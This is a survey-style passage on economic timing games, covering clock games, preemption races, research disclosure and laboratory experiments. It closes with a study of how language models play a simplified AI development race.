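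The traders also never reach common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the example, half the traders know about the bubble by period 45, but it takes until period 90 for half of them to know that half know. The delay benefits the traders because their profits come from the overconfident investors.

A public event can end a bubble even if it reveals nothing about the stock. When traders treat an announcement as a cue to sell, the price crashes if enough of them have already noticed that the stock is overpriced. If too few have, the price holds, and everyone learns from the failed attempt that $t_0$ was fairly recent. Those who sold buy back, and the bubble continues for a while. Abreu and Brunnermeier found that a predictable date, such as a Friday the 13th, has no such effect.

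### The general clock game

In *Clock Games* (2008, final version 2010), Brunnermeier and Morgan adapted the model from a large market, where traders are too small to matter individually, to a small number of players whose individual moves affect the outcome.

There are $I$ players, and the game ends once $K$ of them have moved. A player who moves at time $t$, before the end, receives $e^{gt}$, which grows at rate $g$. Players who have not moved when the game ends receive $e^{gt_0}$, the same as for a move at $t_0$. Moving before $t_0$ is therefore worse than being left over, and moving after it is better. Each player's clock starts with a private signal that $t_0$ has passed, which arrives at a random time between $t_0$ and $t_0 + \eta$. A player whose signal comes at time $t_i$ knows only that $t_0$ lies between $t_i - \eta$ and $t_i$, and that every rival will have had a signal by $t_i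 + \eta$.

If moves are silent, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which each player waits a fixed time $\tau$ after the signal and then moves. To find $\tau$, consider a player who has waited that long, and let $z = t_i - t_0$ be the time by which the signal lagged behind $t_0$. Waiting slightly longer raises the payoff at the rate $g$. If the game ends first, the payoff falls from $e^{g(t_i + \tau)}$ to $e^{gt_0}$, a loss of $1 - e^{-g(\tau + z)}$ as a share of the current amount. The player is indifferent when

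$$g = h\,\bigl(1 - e^{-g\tau}\,E[e^{-gz}]\bigr),$$

where $E$ is the average over the possible values of $z$ if the game ends at that moment. Solving for the delay gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{g}\left(\ln\frac{h}{h - g} + \ln E[e^{-gz}]\right).$$

Because everyone waits equally long, the game ends at that moment only if the $K$th of the player's $I - 1$ rivals received a signal exactly when the player did. Both $h$ and the average therefore depend on how the signals are spread and not on $\tau$. Working out the two terms leads to the formula

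$$\tau = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\lambda\,\Phi(K, I, \eta(\lambda - g))}{g - (g - \lambda)\,\Phi(K, I, \eta\lambda)},$$

in which $\Phi$ is the Kummer function, an infinite series that a computer can easily add up:

$$\Phi(a, b, x) = 1 + \frac{a}{b}x + \frac{a(a+1)}{b(b+1)}\frac{x^2}{2!} + \cdots$$

For a laboratory experiment, Brunnermeier and Morgan chose six players and three places, with $g$ at 2% and $\lambda$ at 1% per period. With a window of 90 periods, $\Phi(3, 6, -0.9)$ is 0.647 and $\Phi(3, 6, 0.9)$ is 1.591, so

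$$\tau = 50\,\ln\frac{0.647}{2 - 1.591} \approx 23 \text{ periods}.$$

At that point, the game has a 2.7% chance of ending each period, and a player still in the game when it ends would lose 74% of the current amount on average. The expected loss is therefore 2% per period, which equals the gain from waiting.

### Closer clocks mean shorter delays

If the window shrinks from 90 periods to 50, the delay falls from 23 periods to 5. Because players receive their signals closer together, the chance of the game ending is 4.5% per period when a player moves, instead of 2.7%. Players then accept an average loss of only 45%, which they reach much sooner. If all the signals came at once, each player would try to move just before the others, so nobody would wait.

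The delay is also shorter when places are scarce. With a 90-period window and six players, the formula gives a delay of about 9 periods if there are two places, 23 if there are three and 64 if there are four. Adding players while keeping the number of places the same shortens the delay too.

If the numbers of players and places grow in proportion, the delay also falls, but not to zero. With half as many places as players, it approaches 19.5 periods as the group grows, which is the delay in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model with the same numbers. In a larger group, successive players' signals are closer together, so a player who waits too long is more likely to be overtaken.

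### When moves are visible

In the noisy version, the first move reveals to everyone that $t_0$ has passed. The remaining players then all move at once, even those who have not yet had a signal, because they know that only $K - 1$ places remain and that moving now gives a higher payoff than being left without a place. A random draw decides who gets the places. Economists call this herding. It differs from the investment waves in Chamley and Gale's model, where firms welcome investment by others and do not compete for places.

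The first mover still waits after receiving a signal. Let this delay be $\tau_1$, and let $h_1$ be the chance per period that some rival moves first. A player who is beaten has a $(K-1)/(I-1)$ chance of getting a place in the rush that follows, and so loses out with probability $(I-K)/(I-1)$. The player is indifferent when

$$g = h_1\,\frac{I - K}{I - 1}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-g\tau_1}\,E[e^{-gz}]\bigr),$$

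where the average is now over the values of $z$ that are possible if a rival makes the first move at that moment. With a 90-period window, this gives a delay of 18.5 periods. Brunnermeier and Morgan report 14, but their final formula contains the factor $Ig/(I - K + 1)$ where their own indifference condition implies $(I-1)g/(I-K)$. The first mover waits less than in the silent game by either calculation.

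The table uses the indifference conditions. The dates are averages, counted in periods from $t_0$.

| Six players, three places | Window 90, silent | Window 90, noisy | Window 50, silent | Window 50, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's delay after the signal | 22.9 | 18.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Date of the first move | 35.8 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| Date the game ends | 61.5 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 14.8 |

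Visible moves end the game sooner in both cases, because the second and third players no longer wait for their own clocks. The first move comes sooner if the window is long and later if it is short. The effect reverses at a window of about 76 periods, or 60 by the published formula.

In the noisy game a player has to worry about the first rival to move instead of the third, which raises the risk of losing out. But a player who has seen no move can infer that no rival received an earlier signal. The date $t_0$ is then probably recent, so the payoff has not grown much since and the player has less to lose. In a very large group the higher risk of losing out completely outweighs this second effect, and the first mover's delay falls to zero.

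Brunnermeier and Morgan expect most real cases to lie between the two versions, with moves more tightly bunched the easier they are to observe.

### Rushes that nobody sees coming

A sudden rush doesn't prove that players can see each other move. Park and Smith model a radio contest that rewards only the fifth caller. They assume that all moves are silent, waiting is costly and nobody has private information, and they still find rushes.

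Their smallest example has three callers and a prize of 1 for the second. Waiting until time $t$ costs $t$. Let $G$ be the probability that a given rival has called by then, so that a caller is second with probability $2G(1 - G)$. Someone who calls at the very start, before anyone else, wins nothing and pays nothing. Callers who mix over later times must do equally well at each of them, so

$$2G(1 - G) = t, \qquad G(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2t}\bigr).$$

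Calls trickle in until $t = 3/8$, when each player has called with probability 1/4. Everyone who is left then calls at once. A player who calls just before the rush wins with probability 3/8. A player who joins it has a one-third chance if both rivals are also in it and a one-half chance if exactly one is, which again comes to

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{6}{16}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

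The chance of being second would keep rising until $G$ reached 1/2. But if the rush came that late, a player who joined it would win only a third of the time, so players would call just before it instead. Preemption therefore ends the war of attrition early. In another equilibrium, everyone calls at the start and each player wins with probability 1/3. Players would be better off there, because in the gradual equilibrium waiting uses up the whole value of the prize.

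If the first and third callers win instead of the second, the rush comes at the beginning. Each player calls immediately with probability 3/4, and those who wait call gradually afterwards.

*Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) extends the analysis to very large groups in which payoffs also rise and then fall over time. If a place in the middle of the order is best, every equilibrium contains a rush, and its timing depends on how the first and last places compare with the average. Greed means that the last place is better than average, and fear means that the first place is. The earlier *Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009) compares the opportunity to a crop that ripens and then rots. Rushes come late when players are greedy, because each hopes to outlast the others.

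### Launching a product

In their 2006 version of *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan illustrate the theory with portable music players. The Diamond Rio was an early market leader but never gained wide acceptance, and Apple's later iPod soon displaced it. Brunnermeier and Morgan attribute Apple's continuing lead to the maturing of small hard drives and to an agreement with major music providers that let Apple distribute music legally. Creative Labs, Dell and SanDisk followed with technologically similar products but took little of Apple's market share.

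The example fits the basic trade-off. Waiting brought better components and a readier market, but a firm that waited too long found that rivals had already taken the market. Firms plausibly also recognised the right moment at different times and couldn't tell what their rivals had concluded, although the example contains no direct evidence of this.

The payoffs fit less well. In the clock game, a player who moves in time keeps the full reward whatever happens later, whereas the Rio lost its lead to a later entrant. Players left over in the model still receive the payoff from a move at $t_0$, but a firm that launches too late can lose its investment. Brunnermeier and Morgan acknowledge that they leave out product quality and most of the effect that earlier launches have on later profits. Both mattered here, and the iPod won partly because it was a better product. Park and Smith's rewards for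 rank capture part of this. They note that early followers often do best in a new market because the leader has already created it.

The noisy version seems to suit product launches because rivals can see them. It predicts that rivals will launch immediately after the first launch, which they can do only if they have a finished product ready. Brunnermeier and Morgan note that development time may delay the response. If the delay is long enough, the silent version describes the timing better, as it does for film releases.

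## 2003–2017: preemption when each rival alone knows its own progress

In the adoption models of the 1980s, each firm knew its rival's costs and could work out when the rival would want to move. Competitors in a research race usually can't do this, because they hide how far they have come. A firm then has to judge its rival's readiness from the fact that the rival hasn't moved yet, which can be reassuring or alarming depending on what the rival is hiding.

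### A rival with unknown costs

*Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999; journal version 2003) studies an investment that only one firm can make, such as Wal-Mart's stores in towns too small for two discount stores. The project's income fluctuates randomly, and the first firm to invest takes the whole market. Each firm knows its own cost of investing but only the probability distribution of its rival's.

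Even without a rival, a firm does better to wait until the project is worth clearly more than it costs, because income may fall after the money is spent. Let $V$ be the expected value of the project's income and $k$ the firm's cost. The firm should invest when

$$\frac{V}{k} = \frac{\beta + h}{\beta + h - 1}.$$

$\beta$ depends on the interest rate and on the expected growth and volatility of income. With an interest rate of 2.5%, no expected growth and a volatility of 10%, $\beta$ is 2.79. The danger from the rival is $h$, the percentage chance that the rival invests when income rises by 1% to a new high. Without a rival, $h$ is zero.

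Lambrecht and Perraudin give special attention to costs that follow a Pareto distribution, in which low costs are common and high ones increasingly rare. Then $h$ is constant, and it is larger when the possible costs are closer together. The last row of the table follows from their formulas. The firm with the lower cost always invests first, so the two firms together lose value only because that firm invests too early.

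| | No rival | Costs vary widely ($h = 1.5$) | Costs vary less ($h = 6$) | Costs nearly equal ($h = 24$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project value at which a firm invests, as a multiple of its cost | 1.56 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Share of the value of waiting that the firms keep | 100% | 90% | 57% | 22% |

If both firms had the same cost and knew it, preemption would leave neither with any profit. Uncertainty about the rival's cost limits this loss.

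A firm learns about its rival only when income reaches a new high. If the rival still hasn't invested, the firm can rule out the lowest costs it had thought the rival might have, which raises the value of the waiting firm. If costs follow a Pareto distribution, this doesn't make the firm more patient, because the rival is still just as likely to invest during the next 1% rise in income.

Private costs do not help every firm. A firm that knows its costs are clearly lower than its rival's can wait until just before the rival would break even, and may earn more than if it had to guess the rival's costs.

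### Progress made in secret

If a rival's cost is fixed, a longer wait can only raise others' estimate of that cost. But when rivals differ in their progress, one that has not moved may have been improving its position while it waited. Hopenhayn and Squintani build their model on this possibility.

Two firms each work on an innovation. Improvements of random size arrive at random times, and each firm sees only its own. At any time, a firm can patent what it has, which ends the race and gives the other firm a lower payoff. Until then, each firm pays for its research. It knows how much its rival is spending, and so how quickly the rival's improvements tend to arrive, but all it can observe of the rival's progress is that the rival hasn't filed.

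In equilibrium, a firm files once its innovation is worth more than a threshold $z(t)$, which falls as time passes. The falling threshold makes the firms' beliefs easy to calculate. Innovations only improve and the threshold only falls, so a rival that is below the threshold today has been below it all along. A firm can therefore ignore the history of the race and use

$$\Pr(\text{rival's innovation is worth at most } y) = \frac{F(t, y)}{F(t, z(t))}, \qquad y \le z(t),$$

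where $F(t, y)$ is the probability that $t$ years of research produce an innovation worth $y$ or less.

A simple case shows how far the threshold can fall. It sets aside a technical condition that values cannot grow without limit. Suppose that each firm makes one improvement a year on average, that improvements follow an exponential distribution with an average value of 1, that research is free and that the loser gets nothing. With an interest rate of 20%, a firm at the threshold is indifferent between filing and waiting when

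$$1 = 0.2z + hz.$$

The left side is the improvement the firm can expect in a year. The right side is the interest it gives up plus the expected loss from being beaten, where $h$ is the rate at which the rival files. A firm with no rival would wait for an innovation worth 5.

At the start of the race, the rival has nothing. It will file soon only if its first improvement is worth more than $z$, which has probability $e^{-z}$. Substituting this for $h$ gives a threshold of 4.80, so the firms begin almost as patiently as if they had no competition. Much later, a rival that still hasn't filed is most likely just below the threshold, and any improvement would make it file. $h$ is then 1, and the threshold falls to 0.83. A firm with an innovation worth 2 will therefore keep it secret early in the race but patent it later, even if it has had no news in between.

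### Why secrecy slows disclosure

If the firms could see each other's progress, each would know when the other was about to file, and preemption would make the threshold low from the beginning. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that a race with visible progress ends, at the latest, when the average of the two innovations reaches the low threshold that the secret race approaches only after a long time. That threshold is 0.83 in the example. Firms that hide their progress take longer to file on average, because a firm that cannot tell whether its rival is close to filing has less reason to hurry.

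When progress is visible, there are many equilibria, because a firm that expects its rival to file at once should file at once too. For their comparison, Hopenhayn and Squintani use the equilibrium in which the public race lasts longest, which, if anything, favors public progress.

They also ask what the firms would do as a team that pooled its information and shared the proceeds. Late in the race, the team would wait longer to file than competing firms do, since nobody could preempt it. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, the team would wait longer throughout the race. In the example, it would wait until its better innovation was worth at least 5. Secrecy therefore benefits competing firms by moving them closer to what they would choose together. Customers may not benefit, since they get the innovation later, so Hopenhayn and Squintani expect secret preparations to enter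 a market to harm consumers.

Stronger patents can also delay disclosure. Suppose that in the same example a firm keeps only a share $\alpha$ of its innovation's value, pays $c_0$ to develop the innovation after filing and pays $c$ a year for research. The late threshold becomes

$$z = \frac{1}{1.2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(c_0 - \frac{c}{1.2}\right).$$

Expensive research makes firms file early to stop paying for it, while expensive development makes them wait until they have something worth developing. A larger share $\alpha$ makes both costs matter less. If research is the larger burden, so that the bracket is negative, stronger patents raise the threshold and firms file later.

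The evidence for the model is indirect. Patenting accelerated in the United States from the mid-1980s. Hopenhayn and Squintani think this may partly reflect easier industrial espionage, in addition to the usual explanations such as laws that favoured patent holders, because leaks make a race more like one with public progress. They also note that mechanical and chemical firms take out more patents than computer and communications firms, but that these patents are cited less. This pattern fits the model, since researchers in the older mechanical and chemical fields probably know better what their competitors can achieve, but the fields differ in many other ways.

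### Rivals who enter at secret times

A firm may not know whether it has a rival. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti 2010, published 2012), each of two players gets an idea at a random, secret time and cannot act before then. The value of acting first depends only on the date, so an old idea is worth no more than a new one. This value rises for a while and later falls, and a player who is beaten gets nothing.

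Waiting is worthwhile as long as the value of acting first grows faster, in percentage terms, than the rate at which a rival might appear. After the date when the two become equal, anyone who gets an idea acts on it immediately. Players who got an idea earlier spread their moves over a period before that date, so that the higher value of moving later exactly offsets the greater risk of being beaten.

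Suppose that a market grows by 5% a year, the interest rate is 10% and an investment made in year 5 would just break even. A firm without rivals would wait until year 18.9 to invest. In year $t$, a firm that does not yet have an idea gets one at a rate of $t$% a year. The formulas then give this course of events.

| | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | Year 10.6 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What firms with an idea do | Wait | Begin to invest | Stop waiting | Invest at once |
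| Rate at which a first investment occurs, per year | 0 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Probability that the rival has no idea yet, if nobody has invested | 88% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Competition is intense when the first moves begin, weakens until year 10.6, and then strengthens as ideas become more frequent. Bobtcheff and Mariotti predict that patenting will follow the same U shape.

The last row shows how the meaning of silence changes. Before year 7.5, nobody acts, so silence gives no information and a rival becomes more likely as time passes. Between years 7.5 and 10.6, any rival with an idea would probably have acted, so each quiet month makes such a rival less likely. In the race with secret progress, by contrast, a long silence suggests that the rival is about to file.

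A firm that gets its idea early expects 42% of what it would earn with no threat of competition. If both firms had been ready from the start and had known it, they would have raced to invest in year 5 and earned nothing. The more slowly ideas arrive, the closer the outcome comes to that of Reinganum's first adopter, who faces no threat of preemption. If ideas arrive very quickly, the firms behave like those in Fudenberg and Tirole's model and lose the whole gain from waiting.

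### How long to keep an idea

Most ideas improve with work, so in *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013; published 2017) the value of an idea depends on how long its owner has had it. The paper opens with the example of Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a full account of natural selection but agreed to publish a sketch after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a similar theory in 1858.

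Two researchers have breakthroughs at random, secret times, each at a rate $m$ per year. The first to publish gets all the credit. If the rate is constant, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both keep their ideas for the same length of time whenever the breakthrough comes. To find that time, let an idea kept for $d$ years be worth $L(d) = 1 - e^{-d}$, and ignore discounting. Waiting slightly longer raises the idea's value at the percentage rate $L'(d)/L(d)$. The rival publishes at the rate $m$, because it has breakthroughs at that rate and keeps each for the same time. The two rates must be equal:

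$$\frac{e^{-d}}{1 - e^{-d}} = m, \qquad d = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad L(d) = \frac{1}{1 + m}.$$

A researcher without a rival would keep improving the idea forever, because this example has no penalty for delay itself. With a rival, the published work is worth 0.67 if breakthroughs come every two years on average and 0.33 if they come every six months.

| Breakthroughs per researcher per year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
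|---|---|---|---|
| Years a researcher keeps an idea | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Value of the published work | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average years until the first publication | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| The same if breakthroughs were visible | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The last row covers a variation on the example in which researchers can see each other's breakthroughs and react at once. The first to have a breakthrough can then safely keep improving the idea until the other has one too, and publishes at that moment. The wait lasts $1/m$ years on average, which is longer than under secrecy, but the average value of the work is $1/(1 + m)$, the same as under secrecy.

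This is the opposite of what happens in the patent race, because seeing a rival's progress would tell each side something different. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, both firms always have something they could patent, so seeing the rival's progress would show each firm how soon it might be beaten. A researcher without a breakthrough, however, has nothing to publish. Under secrecy, researchers can't reassure themselves by seeing that their rival has no breakthrough and so poses no danger for now.

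With discounting, a researcher working alone has a best date to publish, which makes the effect of a rival easier to measure. Bobtcheff and colleagues calculate a case in which an idea's payoff grows by 5% a year, publishing it has a fixed cost and the discount rate is 10%. A lone researcher would hold the idea for 13.86 years before publishing. With one rival and an average of one year to a breakthrough, the wait drops to 0.93 years, and each researcher's expected payoff is 9.1% of the lone researcher's.

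Progress in a field can raise or lower the quality of published work. If breakthroughs become more frequent, researchers publish sooner and their work is less mature. If ideas gain value at a faster percentage rate at every age, researchers wait longer to publish them. The most mature work tends to come early in a field's life if the breakthrough rate rises over time, and late if it falls.

Researchers of unequal ability also wait different lengths of time before publishing. A researcher who has breakthroughs more often faces a less dangerous rival and so keeps ideas longer, while the slower one publishes hastily. Bobtcheff and colleagues connect this with a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who examined the effects of Soviet mathematicians arriving in the United States after 1992. American mathematicians in the same specialities published less afterwards, and their papers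 attracted fewer citations. Hasty publication would explain the fall in quality, but it would not by itself explain why they published fewer papers.

### How much evidence to gather

In all these models, players decide when to act but not how much to learn. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), by Guo Bai, lets them decide how much to learn as well. Two players investigate a risky project and act on it in secret. Conclusive good or bad news may arrive, and bad projects are revealed faster than good ones, so a player who has heard nothing grows more optimistic.

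A player without a rival would gather evidence up to a fixed level of confidence and then go ahead. With a rival, a fixed stopping point fails for the same reason that a fixed date fails in the silent duel. Players gather evidence for some time and then, if they have heard nothing, stop at a random time and take the risk.

Competition can also lead players to forgo free evidence, because gathering it takes time. In Bai's example, a good project gives the first player to act 1 and the second 0.3, or 0.5 each if they act together. With a bad project, the first loses 1 and the second 1.7, or 1.5 each if they act together. A lone player with free evidence would wait until the truth was clear. With a rival, there is an equilibrium in which both act immediately without gathering evidence, if they are confident enough that the project is good. Bai's formula puts this threshold at 75%. That seems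 too low when evidence is nearly free, since a player could let the rival go first, learn the truth and still collect 0.3 from a good project. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 88%.

The outcome changes again if coming second is worse than not taking part. Suppose the second player loses 0.5 even when the project is good, and that good news about a good project arrives at a rate of 0.6 a year. A player who has heard nothing after 1.83 years should give up, even though the project looks better by then than it did at the start, because if it is good, the rival has probably already found out and acted.

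## 1974–2026: how people and language models play timing games in experiments

The equilibrium of a timing game can take a page of algebra or a computer to find. To test whether people come close to it anyway, experimenters have paid volunteers to play the same game many times, with the odds known and rivals' moves either shown or hidden.

### Duels and races to invest

Researchers began running laboratory experiments on duels in the 1970s. Kahan and Rapoport's *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents* (1975) extended earlier experiments on equally accurate duelists to pairs with unequal accuracy. Ten pairs of men each played 256 noisy duels at a computer over two sessions. The experimenters varied the players' accuracy and starting number of bullets, and compared the results with the game-theoretic solution.

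That solution is demanding because players must work out a new firing time after every miss they hear. If two equally accurate players have $m$ and $n$ bullets, the first shot should come when accuracy reaches $1/(m+n)$. With three bullets against two, that is 1/5. If the shot misses, four bullets are left and the next shot should come at 1/4. Unequal accuracy makes the calculation harder.

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) tested a race between investors with private costs, much like Lambrecht and Perraudin's but with three investors instead of two. 72 students watched the value of a project move across a screen. It started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% every fifth of a second, with rises slightly more likely. The project also had a chance of vanishing, about 3.5% a second in half the sessions and 1.5% in the others. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80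 and could invest whenever the value was above it. The first to invest earned the value minus the cost, and the other two earned nothing. Everyone played 10 rounds alone, 25 against two rivals and 10 more alone, and average pay was $19.56.

Players didn't learn whether a rival had invested until the round was over, so the moves were silent. Silence should make no difference in this game, because the losers get nothing whatever they do next, but it let the experimenters see when many of the losers would have invested.

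If a project costs 65, a lone investor should wait until it is worth 97.5 (1.5 times its cost) when projects vanish quickly, or 117 (1.8 times) when they vanish slowly. With two rivals, the investor should act at a value slightly below 70, and the rate at which projects vanish should hardly matter, because losing the project to a rival is the more urgent threat.

As predicted, players invested at lower values when they had rivals. With rivals, the median investment came at a value of about 66 or 67, whether projects vanished quickly or slowly, and the spread of choices was close to the equilibrium. Without rivals, the median was about 80 when projects vanished quickly and 87 when they vanished slowly. Lone players were right to wait for a higher value when projects vanished slowly, but in both cases they invested much too soon, which can't have been from fear of a rival. In the races, the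 investor with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time and the one with the highest cost less than 5%. When the investor with the second-lowest cost won, that cost was typically only 2.5 points above the lowest.

In equilibrium, an investor's profit margin over cost shrinks by about one point for every three points of extra cost, but most players seem to have added roughly the same margin whatever their cost. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), the published version, calls the support for shrinking margins "more qualified". In simulations against rivals who played the equilibrium, the best constant margin fell short of the equilibrium strategy's earnings by less than a cent per round.

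Practice did not bring the players closer to the best reply. Their average margins began at 7.1 and 7.8 points in the two kinds of session, almost exactly the equilibrium for players who can use only a constant margin. The margins then fell by an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 points per round, which implies about 4.4 and 2.7 points by the last race. The best constant margin against the rivals they faced was 7.5. Players may have paid more attention to races they had just lost than to profit given up by winning too early, though the experiment did not test this.

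### Clock games with silent and visible sales

Brunnermeier and Morgan tested their clock game on 192 Berkeley students in 2003. They presented the version with six players and three places as a market. Each player held an asset whose price rose by 2% every half-second period, while its true value stopped growing at a random moment. Each player's private signal was a message that the price had passed the true value. These messages arrived at different times over a window of 90 periods, or 50 in some sessions. The third sale ended the round and left the other three players with the true value. Each session had 45 rounds, with new groups each round, and players earned $15.16 on average.

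In pilot sessions, players listened for mouse clicks to work out when others had sold. To keep sales silent, Brunnermeier and Morgan considered playing loud music, but decided to have players sell by moving the pointer onto a button without clicking. Some players then sold by accident, so they excluded sales in the first ten periods of a round from the analysis. In the sessions with visible sales, all the traders saw a message whenever somebody sold.

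The table compares the predictions with average behaviour in the last 25 rounds. Figures are in periods. For visible sales, the figures in brackets come from the model's indifference condition, which differs from the published formula.

| | Silent, window 90 | Silent, window 50 | Visible, window 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of round after the true value stops growing, predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 (32) |
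| End of round, observed | 43.3 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Delay after the signal, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 (18.5) |
| First seller's delay, observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Third seller's delay, observed | 12.3 | 6.7 | – |
| Gap between first and second sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between first and second sale, observed | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

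Players waited longer when signals were further apart, as the theory predicts, but with the wide window they still sold much too soon. The observed delays make these sales look earlier than players intended, because those who planned to wait longest often still held the asset when the round ended. After a statistical correction for these missing sales, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimate delays of 17 periods with the wide window and 11 with the narrow one. On these figures, players sold too early with the wide window but waited about twice as long as they should have with the narrow one. The estimates are rough, and the printed standard errors, 5.3 and 7.5, are too large for the difference between the two delays to be statistically significant, although Brunnermeier and Morgan report that it is.

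Rounds ended about 11 periods sooner when sales were visible, nearly all because the followers sold sooner. The first seller waited about equally long whether or not sales were visible. The indifference condition implies that visibility should shorten the first seller's wait by only 4.5 periods, a difference that an experiment with four visible-sale sessions could easily miss. The null result looks like a failure of the theory when compared with the published formula, which predicts a drop from 23 periods to 14.

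The second sale came about two seconds after the first when sales were visible, and almost twelve seconds after it when they were silent. In theory, everyone else should sell as soon as they see the first sale. Reaction time can't explain the two-second lag, since people respond to a light in about a fifth of a second. Brunnermeier and Morgan think the possibility of mistakes made players slower to follow. A first sale proves that the time to sell has come only if the seller had received a signal, and players knew that the seller might have clicked by accident or lost patience.

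The clock game experiment had no sessions with both visible sales and a narrow window. With that combination, visibility should make the first mover wait longer instead of less, so the experiment did not test the clock game's most surprising prediction.

Elapsed time also affected players, though in theory it is irrelevant. In more than one in ten rounds with the wide window, three traders sold before the price had passed the true value. Players sold before a signal more often when the true value kept growing for longer. Among those who sold in silent rounds with the wide window, every ten extra periods of growth shortened the wait by about 0.7 periods for the first seller and 1.3 for the third. At 2% growth per period, a price that has risen for 150 periods is almost 20 times its starting level. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some players locked in their gains once the price reached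 a level that satisfied them.

### Fixing a date and playing in real time

In theory, a player in a silent clock game does equally well by fixing the wait beforehand or by deciding as the price rises. Kang, Ray and Camerer (2010) compared the two ways of playing in *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*. They repeated the earlier experiment in two groups of subjects and again found that players sold too soon, with delays moving toward the prediction over repeated rounds. Players also sold sooner when they decided in real time than when they committed beforehand.

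Standard theory cannot explain this difference, because the payoffs are the same in both versions. Kang, Ray and Camerer proposed that anxiety builds up after the signal arrives and pushes people to sell. A model that combines this anxiety with learning reproduces three features of the data: delays are too short, even shorter after a late signal, and shorter in real time.

A follow-up, *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games* (Kang and Camerer, 2018), used skin conductance to measure players' anxiety. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, so their skin conducts electricity better, and sensors can record the change within seconds. Delays were again shorter in real-time play, and they were related to skin conductance. But skin conductance also rises with excitement, so the recordings alone can't show that players sold because they feared a crash.

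The result qualifies the claim that moving silently is equivalent to choosing a fixed date in advance. Even when rivals' moves are completely hidden, people who can still act at any moment tend to act sooner than people who have already committed to a date. Anxious players also make the crash happen earlier, so a calm player has to take other players' anxiety into account.

People don't hurry in every timing game. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market decided when to leave. As theory predicts, the less efficient firm tended to leave first, and exit times were close to the predicted values. It made little difference whether the experimenters described the payoffs as gains or losses. A player who waits in that game pays to stay in, whereas a clock-game trader who waits risks a gain already shown on the screen.

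Early moves reappear when players can attack as well as leave. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven had players who privately knew their own strength choose between fighting, fleeing and waiting. The theory predicts that, for some payoffs, weaker players will flee before anyone fights, so giving players time helps them avoid battles. The main predictions held, but some players attacked when they would have done better to wait.

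### How the display changes play

The way a game looks on the screen can matter as much as what players know. In the centipede game, which resembles grab-the-dollar, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should take at once, but players kept passing in experiments, which had usually shown the game as a decision tree. In a Dutch auction, a price falls until one bidder stops it. The usual display is a clock, and bids in those experiments had differed from the equilibrium.

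*Clocks and Trees* (Cox and James, 2012) swapped the usual displays of two games, showing the centipede game with a clock and the Dutch auction as a tree. The study had nearly 600 subjects, according to Fordham University's profile *Duncan James*. After the swap, centipede players stopped at the earliest opportunity, as theory predicts, and bidders in the Dutch auction came close to the equilibrium. Neither display is simply easier to understand, since each brought play closer to the theory in one game but had accompanied departures from it in the other. Haste or patience found with only one display, including in the clock-game experiments, may therefore be partly an effect of the display.

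### Language models in a race between AI companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models in a simplified AI development race that people had already played. Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe adds 1 to a company's progress, while Unsafe adds 1.5 and earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the company that is ahead when it ends wins a prize of 100. The winner may then lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. The loser always keeps its smaller earnings.

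In each round, the companies choose at the same time, and each sees the other's choice and progress only when the round ends. The game tests how players adjust their speed when they can see a rival's. It isn't a timing game, because no player picks a date to launch or stop, and chance decides when the race ends.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. A computer sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

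People responded most to the opponent's last move and took more risks when they were behind. The best predictor of choices differed between models. It was the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, the level of risk for two of the Gemini models, and the opponent's last move for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races with three, four and five players, so its risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. These figures are hard to interpret because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

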